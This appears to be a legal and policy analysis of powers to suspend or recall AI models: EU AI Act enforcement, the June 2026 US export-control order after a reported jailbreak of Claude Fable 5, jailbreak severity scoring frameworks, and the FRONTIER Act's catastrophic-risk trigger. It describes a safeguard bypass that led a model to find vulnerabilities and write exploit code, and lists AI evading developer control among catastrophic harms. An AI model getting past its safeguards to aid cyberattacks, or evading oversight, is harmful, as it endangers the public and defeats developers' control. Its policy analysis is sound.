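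The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

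The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer because, under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, and a developer that fails to comply risks a fine.

On 11 September a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", and that developers should "get their house in order". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. "Extreme cases" is a stricter standard than the text of Article 93, but a spokesman's answer doesn't bind the Commission.

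By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. ENISA's results could support a request under point (b) only if its tests formed part of an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission could use the results to support a restriction or recall under the second and third readings of point (c), even if the tests were not part of such an evaluation.

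In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, including some from Chinese firms, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control. On 12 October the Commission published draft procedural rules for its new powers over AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft rules but asked for better protection for third parties that give the Commission information.

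By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had requested a measure under Article 93 or fined a model developer. No court has interpreted point (c).

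## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced the developer of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to take both models offline, although no American law provided for recalling an AI model. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad. It gave no specific reasons, so lawyers, security researchers and members of Congress had to infer what the department thought was wrong with the models.

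### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

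At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

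The order restricted who could use the models, but it led to a worldwide suspension that also affected American users, whom the order did not cover.

The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

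### The legal basis

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the National Law Review (2026).

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

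- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

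The second ground at least contains a trigger, though not one about defects or safeguards. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it calls requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis, whatever their country or purpose, unprecedented.

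It is also doubtful whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the foreigner's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

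The department's best response is probably to point to *distillation*, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If a foreign company can reproduce a model's abilities from its answers, giving that company access starts to resemble an export. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the program as an export.

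Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the department. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the department's authority "facially plausible" and suggested that answers useful for cyberattacks might themselves count as controlled technology. But he thought the department could defend a ban on all foreign access only by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, so his version of the legal argument depends on how serious the jailbreak was.

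Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### The Amazon report

According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

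Neither the government nor Amazon has publicly confirmed this account in detail. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says researchers at several other companies had also got past the safeguards. If so, the bypass was easier to find than Anthropic's account suggests.

Anthropic tested other models on the same material. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass gave nobody any hacking ability unique to the Mythos model.

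These results are the company's claims about its own product. Even if they are correct, they show only that Fable 5's answers in the Amazon report were unexceptional. A more informative test would use the bypass to have Fable 5 search difficult software that nobody had examined before, then check whether it found flaws that other models missed. Anthropic has not said whether it ran such a test. CNAS recommends that the government reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants, then test them on models from across the industry.

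Anthropic also trained a new classifier to stop the bypass. The company says it blocks the specific technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure doesn't show how well the classifier handles variants of the technique. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Anthropic's case

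Anthropic complied with the order but disputed it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to recall a commercial product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied that standard to everyone.

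This argument is strong because no developer knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak. AI Village, which runs public events where hackers test AI models, made the same point independently in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026). The group granted that Lutnick was right to worry that determined attackers can get past guardrails, but it considered this a basic limitation of large language models and thought that no government could consistently demand perfect resistance.

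Anthropic had designed Fable 5's safeguards assuming that some jailbreaks would succeed. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak would usually unlock something in this "safety margin" before it reached anything dangerous. In its view, the Amazon bypass unlocked only requests within that margin. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attacks. It said outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

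The exploit demonstration is harder to reconcile with this defence. In its July list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, Anthropic classed "exploit development" as a high-risk activity rather than placing it in the low-risk category that largely overlaps with the safety margin. Yet Anthropic had described the behaviour in the Amazon report as routine defensive work. Both descriptions may be fair, since security staff often write a demonstration to prove that a flaw is real, and weak models could apparently produce this one. But the government had some reason to see the incident as more than a false alarm at the edge of the safeguards.

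Anthropic also objected to the procedure, saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

The shutdown also hurt security work. People who maintain software use models like Fable 5 to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and AI Village argued that removing the models did more harm than good. CEPA, another Washington think tank, also concluded that the order hurt defenders. Neither quantified the harm, and defenders still had Opus 4.8 and models from other companies. If Anthropic is right that those models could do everything in the Amazon report, defenders lost little on tasks of that kind. They lost more on difficult tasks, where Fable 5 was better, although its classifiers had already blocked some of that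 work.

### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers and used to lead AI policy at the White House, gave the fullest public account of the government's side in a post the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes the post. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had jailbroken the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls only after Amodei refused. He added that the administration wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

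Sacks rejected the claim that the jailbreak was minor, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Other reports partly support his account. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. But refusing to take a model offline is different from refusing to repair it, and "refused a fix" would be unfair if Anthropic had offered to repair the safeguards while the model stayed online. No public document shows what the government asked for or what Amodei answered.

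Uncertainty is a better argument for the government's order than Sacks's talk of cyberweapons. On 12 June, officials could not know how far the bypass reached. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Attackers could have done lasting damage within days, while most users could switch to an older model. On this view, a short suspension was reasonable even if the bypass later proved harmless. The argument works only if suspensions are short and the authority investigates quickly. Otherwise, any unverified report could shut down a model for weeks.

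A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House also acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might have tried to distil or reverse-engineer it. In April, outsiders had used information from a data breach to gain unauthorized access to a restricted Mythos model. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak and that the company blocks access from inside China. The report of this suspicion comes from one anonymous source, and the government has published no evidence for it.

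Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. As S&P Global (2026) reported, he said the department had acted on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He added that an "is informed" letter didn't need the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application goes through.

Some commentators suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's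 models, and that the department could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly. A written standard would have helped the government as much as the company, because the government could have used it to show that it would treat any developer the same way.

### Four criteria for severity

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic argued that developers had no agreed way to rank jailbreaks and governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It proposed to develop one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft it published in July rates jailbreaks in five bands, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each band several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four criteria:

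- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- *Breadth* is the number of different targets and attack tasks for which the same technique works.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

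The assessor scores each criterion and adds up the results. The total sets a minimum rating, which the assessor may raise (for example, if there is no quick repair) but not lower. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is merely informational, however broad or easy it is.

Nobody has published a score for the Amazon bypass. Public accounts allow only a rough estimate, which depends on whom one believes:

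| Criterion | If Anthropic is right | If Sacks is right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because other models could do the same | High, because it unlocked Mythos's abilities |
| Breadth | Low, because it unlocked one kind of behaviour | Probably high |
| Ease of weaponization | Probably high, because it seems to have taken little skill | Probably high |
| Discoverability | Low if only Amazon had it, higher if others had found it too | The same |
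| *Likely rating* | 0, informational | 3 or 4, high or critical |

The two accounts agree on much of the table, but the first row largely decides the rating, and on Anthropic's account the assessor would stop there. The rating therefore depends on evidence that neither side has published about what Fable 5 could do with the bypass that other tools could not.

Anthropic measures capability gain against whatever tools exist at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today gives them nothing because ordinary scanners detect it. A jailbreak's rating can therefore drop from critical to informational without any change in the model, so a government that used these ratings would have to review its orders regularly.

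In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar system. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, version 1.0 scores jailbreaks from zero to three on four criteria nearly identical to the earlier system's, and again gives capability gain the most weight. A jailbreak scores three on capability gain if the model can then carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards. Sacks alleged something close to this, and Anthropic denied it. The forum stresses that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

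Both systems would rate the models of the companies that developed them. A developer that wants to keep a model online has an incentive to choose a baseline that makes the capability gain look small. Independent researchers can check some of this through Anthropic's jailbreak reporting programme for Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement and may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

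CNAS would give the job to government bodies instead. It proposed its own four criteria while Fable 5 was still offline. One, which it calls *depth*, has no direct counterpart in the industry systems. It measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Depth matters for hacking because an attack usually takes many steps.

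CNAS also wants the government to match its response to the severity of the jailbreak. The government could have the developer patch the flaw, correct the safeguards more broadly, limit access to verified users or, in the extreme case, cut off public access. But neither CNAS nor the industry systems specify how severe a jailbreak must be for each response. Anthropic has committed only to start deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe class. A law would still have to set the level at which an authority may force a developer to act.

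### What trigger the order implied

Lutnick gave no specific reasons for the order, so what prompted it has to be inferred from the department's actions and officials' later statements. Three explanations are plausible.

The broadest is that any bypass of the safeguards is enough if the underlying model is dangerous. This fits Sacks's remarks about a cyberweapon, and it is the standard that Anthropic said would halt all releases. It fits the department's treatment of other companies less well. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. In July FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. *FAR.AI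 Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had improved the safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about the version of 9 June. A jailbreak may also do less harm if the model is less capable at hacking. Still, a government that treated every bypass as grounds for removal would have had reason to act against other models too.

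A second possibility is that a bypass triggers an order only if the developer refuses to fix it. This fits Sacks's account and the department's decision to lift the controls after Anthropic had trained the new classifier. It also resembles the EU's usual procedure for dangerous products, in which correction comes before recall. But refusal alone can't be enough, because a developer may be right to refuse to fix a trivial flaw. The authority still has to show that the flaw was serious enough to need fixing.

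Lutnick may also have acted on suspected Chinese access, which would explain two features of the order that a jailbreak of Fable 5 does not. First, the order restricted access by nationality, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Second, it covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to stop those partners from using Mythos 5. But suspected Chinese access does not explain why a better classifier on Fable 5 was enough to end the controls on both models.

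None of these explanations fits all the facts. The department may have had several concerns and used the one legal tool that let it act that evening. The sequence in which the models returned suggests that the department cared at least as much about who used them as about what they could do. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because its users were organizations the government had approved. Fable 5 returned once the safeguards for everyone else were stronger.

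### What the order left unstated

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, who had tested the models, whether other models had the same capability, and whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria.

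US vehicle law and the EU's AI Act normally let a company respond before the authority demands a recall, but Anthropic had to comply before it could challenge the evidence.

The department never said how likely or severe the harm had to be, or what it was comparing the models' risk with. The emergency power in the proposed FRONTIER Act would at least require an imminent catastrophic risk. Kessler told the House committee that the government makes its own assessments through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the department. The department has not published an assessment of the Amazon bypass. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department either acted before it had the researchers' view or thought even very strong safeguards were not enough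 for this model.

The missing standard also made it hard to judge whether a milder measure would have worked. Lutnick could have given Anthropic a few days to deploy a better classifier, or ordered it to block a wider range of cybersecurity requests in the meantime. Rozenshtein pointed out that the broad order might also keep foreign employees at Anthropic from working on the problems that worried the government. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 only after two weeks. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blamed the lack of a trusted process for evaluating models and of proportionate remedies when an evaluation finds a problem.

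Other developers have little guidance on how to avoid a similar order. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary arrangement under which they could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the arrangement. But Anthropic says it worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release, and it still received the letter three days afterwards.

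## The FRONTIER Act: imminent catastrophic risk

Six weeks after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, two members of the House of Representatives proposed giving his office an explicit power to suspend AI models. Under section 8 of their FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the Secretary must first find that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Lutnick never stated a threshold for the June order, and the EU's AI Act has none for recalling a model. The FRONTIER Act defines its threshold in some detail, but its definition of "imminent" may cover far more than the word suggests.

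The main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft on AI, then split it so that each part could go to the right committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They introduced the part about the most powerful models on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two committees that day and no further action as of September.

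Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, but by late November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan was rewriting the bill. She had published a summary of a version that would let stricter state laws survive, but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for safety rules but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because the White House remains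 Republican. None of the reported changes concerns section 8, so the July text is still the best guide to it.

### What counts as catastrophic

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

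- it gives someone help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require that anyone has already been hurt. It sets a minimum for the size of the possible harm but not for its probability, because it doesn't define "material". Two Secretaries might therefore disagree about whether a one in a million chance of a pandemic is material.

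The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model defrauded 10,000 people of $200,000 each in unrelated scams, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The bill counts intangible property as property, but not the value of shares. It doesn't specify whether income that a company loses while its computers are down counts, although this can be a large part of the cost of a cyberattack. It also doesn't define "cyber weapon", which would have mattered in June, when David Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about whether the jailbroken Fable 5 was one.

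Information a model gives out does not count if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This is a test of marginal risk, but its baseline is unusual in excluding other AI models. A developer can't defend a dangerous answer by pointing to a competitor's model that gives the same one, so new releases don't gradually raise the level of danger the law tolerates. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office mentions only an exclusion for "publicly accessible information", without the qualification about foundation models.

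A court would probably disregard rival models under both the exclusion and the first item in the list, even though the first item requires help that is "not publicly available" and has no such qualification. A developer could argue that anything a free chatbot will do is publicly available, but the careful wording of the exclusion would then achieve very little for weapons.

### Present or impending

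The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". In the bill, a "catastrophic risk" is a chance of disaster, and that chance can be present today even if the disaster would come years from now. This differs from ordinary English, where an imminent danger is one that is about to strike.

Suppose testers estimate a 1 in 200 chance that a new model will help someone release a deadly virus within five years, and the Secretary considers that risk material. If "imminent" describes the risk, the Secretary can suspend the model on the day of its release, because the risk already exists. If "imminent" describes the harm, the Secretary needs some sign that an attack is near, such as a group with access to a laboratory using the model to plan one.

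The first reading follows the words more closely. US courts normally apply a statute's own definition of a term, and this definition doesn't mention when the harm would occur. "Impending" still has a function, since it covers a model in training that is about to acquire a dangerous ability. The reading also suits the hazard, because switching off the model may no longer help once an attacker has the instructions for making a weapon.

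Other parts of the bill suggest the second reading. The Secretary may skip advance notice only if the "imminence" of the risk leaves no time for it, so imminence there must refer to how much time is left. The bill also requires private verification bodies, which would assess the largest developers, to alert the Secretary when a model's safeguards are inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". This implies that a model with inadequate safeguards can pose a catastrophic risk that is not imminent. On the first reading, that would hardly ever be true of a model already in use.

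The first reading, that any present risk is imminent, would also let the Secretary suspend a model that its verification body had just approved. These bodies judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the sponsors clearly expect some models with such a risk to remain in use. But section 8 doesn't mention benefits.

A court might well prefer the second reading for these reasons. But courts can't normally review an order in its first weeks, and until they can, the Secretary's interpretation would apply. The sponsors could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm be likely to occur before slower measures could prevent it.

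### From preliminary determination to court review

The Secretary has to act in two stages, with a provisional order first and a final order later:

1. *Preliminary determination.* The Secretary provisionally determines that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who has no veto.
2. *Notice.* The developer gets notice, an opportunity to cure the problem and a chance to be heard. If the Secretary decides there is no time for this, the reasons must accompany the order in writing, and the opportunity to cure must follow promptly.
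3. *Provisional order.* The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. It must describe where the risk comes from, any corrective action that would remove the risk, and the criteria for lifting the order.
4. *Hearing.* The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the application. The developer can see everything the Secretary relied on. The Secretary has to demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
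5. *Final order.* The Secretary makes a written finding that gives the facts and main reasons, with a technical assessment if the department has published methods for one. The final order lasts 90 days.
6. *Renewal.* The Secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, without limit, but needs a new finding on current facts each time.
7. *Rescission.* The Secretary must lift the order, fully or partly, once the stated criteria are met or the risk is no longer imminent and catastrophic. A developer can apply for this at any time and must have an answer within 14 days.
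8. *Court review.* After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is still in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after ruling on it. If the Secretary takes too long, the provisional order lapses and the model can return. A second provisional order would need materially different facts.

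The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal procurement rules use the same phrase in the standard for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary would need less evidence than NHTSA, which has to prove that a vehicle defect more likely than not exists.

An order can restrict a model for particular users, purposes or means of access instead of switching it off entirely, and the restrictions can depend on whether the developer has put specified safeguards in place. For example, the Secretary could keep a model away from the general public until a classifier blocks a certain jailbreak, while hospitals and security firms continue to use it. An order can also cover a developer's internal use of a model it has never released. Section 8 could have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that took part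 in the Hugging Face attack, whereas the AI Act's recall power probably couldn't have.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. This stops a developer from evading the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so someone outside these groups who had already downloaded openly released weights could apparently keep using them.

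The civil penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored a provisional order for 45 days could owe up to $450 million. Anyone who wilfully violates an order risks up to ten years in prison.

### Fable 5 under section 8

If the FRONTIER Act had been law in June 2026, Lutnick could have served a provisional order on the evening of 12 June. This is how the deadlines would have run if Anthropic had waited until the last day to ask for a hearing, compared with what happened:

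| Date | Under section 8 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Provisional order, with written reasons for giving no notice | Lutnick's letter arrives and both models go offline |
| 15 June | Deadline for sending Congress the order and its basis | – |
| 18 June | – | Four House members ask for the evidence |
| 22 June | Deadline for requesting a hearing | – |
| 26 June | – | Trusted partners may use Mythos 5 again |
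| 30 June | – | Lutnick lifts the remaining controls |
| 22 July | Deadline for the Secretary's ruling after the hearing | – |
| 24 July | Final order, if the Secretary issues one that day, and first ordinary court challenge | – |
| 27 July | Provisional order lapses if there is no final order | – |
| 22 October | Final order of 24 July lapses unless renewed | – |

The actual controls ended after 18 days, well before the Secretary would have had to rule on a hearing, so the bill could have made the suspension longer, though Lutnick could still have lifted it early. Anthropic's main gain would have been information. It received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, whereas section 8 would have required the order to include the source of the risk and how to get the models back online. Once its new classifier was ready, Anthropic could have applied for rescission and had an answer within two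 weeks.

By Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or take it down. Lutnick might have claimed that this request had already given the company notice and an opportunity to cure. The bill doesn't require written notice or set a minimum time for the cure, so a telephone call and a few hours might be enough.

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued on 23 June, would have had no case then, because no court could have reviewed the provisional order until a final order replaced it.

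It is harder to predict whether the facts would have met the trigger. Anthropic's main defence was that other models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. That defence carries little weight under the bill, because the baseline excludes other AI models. A stronger argument would have been that finding some flaws and writing one exploit falls far short of a billion-dollar attack. The government would have answered that the bypass might have unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities, and that nobody yet knew its extent. That uncertainty might have justified a provisional order, but a final order would have required Lutnick to find that the bypass did create a risk on that scale, which the public evidence doesn't show.

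Section 8 would also have allowed narrower measures. Nothing in the Amazon report concerned Mythos 5's trusted partners, so an order about the jailbreak could have exempted them.

### Would the exclusivity clause have stopped the June order?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. A restriction that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once.

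On its face, the clause would not have barred Lutnick's export-control order against Fable 5. The clause depends on the government's ground for acting, and Lutnick's letter cited national security and foreign military intelligence, not mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

Anthropic could have argued that the stated ground was not the real one. The clause applies if catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason. Sacks's remarks about a cyberweapon would have helped the company, as would the department's decision to lift the controls after Anthropic improved a classifier, a change that has little to do with foreign spies. But Anthropic would have had to prove what officials were thinking, and the reports of suspected Chinese access to Mythos would have supported the government's version. The clause would probably not have barred the June order, but it would have given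 Anthropic a reasonable case.

The clause also creates a bad incentive. A Secretary with strong evidence of a catastrophe has to follow the section 8 procedure, but one who is worried about something smaller, or who describes the worry differently, can still send an export-control letter with no hearing and no end date. How often this happened would depend on the meaning of "imminent". The wide reading would give the Secretary more power under section 8 but less room to use other laws, because the clause would cover more of the government's possible reasons. A developer might therefore prefer it, even though it makes suspension easier. To close the gap completely, Congress would have to ban export controls on access to hosted models or attach similar procedural rights to them.

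### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, used a different trigger. It prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers had to decide before release whether their own models were too dangerous, without waiting for an official finding, and the harm did not have to be imminent. Unlike section 8, the word "unreasonable", which US vehicle law also uses, leaves room to weigh a danger against the burden of avoiding it.

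This rule was broader than section 8 but vaguer. Carmakers can consult decades of court decisions on which risks are unreasonable, but AI developers would have had none, and would have learned whether they had judged a risk correctly only when the state sued.

The final law appears not to include the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and the amended law focuses on transparency and incident reporting, much like California's. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists it among the state laws that the FRONTIER Act's July text is meant to override.

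The July text might not stop a state from trying again to ban dangerous releases. It overrides state rules for developers on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. Such a ban does not clearly fall under any of them. But another clause preserves state rules on the *use* of AI only if they impose no obligations on developers concerning a model's release, which suggests the sponsors wanted to keep states out of release decisions too.

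### Objections to section 8

Supporters of regulation gave the bill a mixed welcome. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Trahan told critics of the earlier draft that the sponsors had taken their concerns seriously, and in a statement carried by Capitol Releases called the bill the strongest of its kind. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, conceded that it was "not perfect" but argued that Congress needed something that could pass and become law (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

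One objection is that the threshold is too high. The Secretary cannot use section 8 against a model that could help someone kill 30 people, or against one that contributes to hundreds of separate deaths. The usual reply is that such a drastic power, which can stop a company from using its own research model, should be limited to the worst cases, and that lawsuits and state rules on the use of AI can address the rest. This is a fair defence of the 50-death figure but a weaker one of the single-incident rule, because millions of people use a hosted model, and it could easily do great damage through many small harms.

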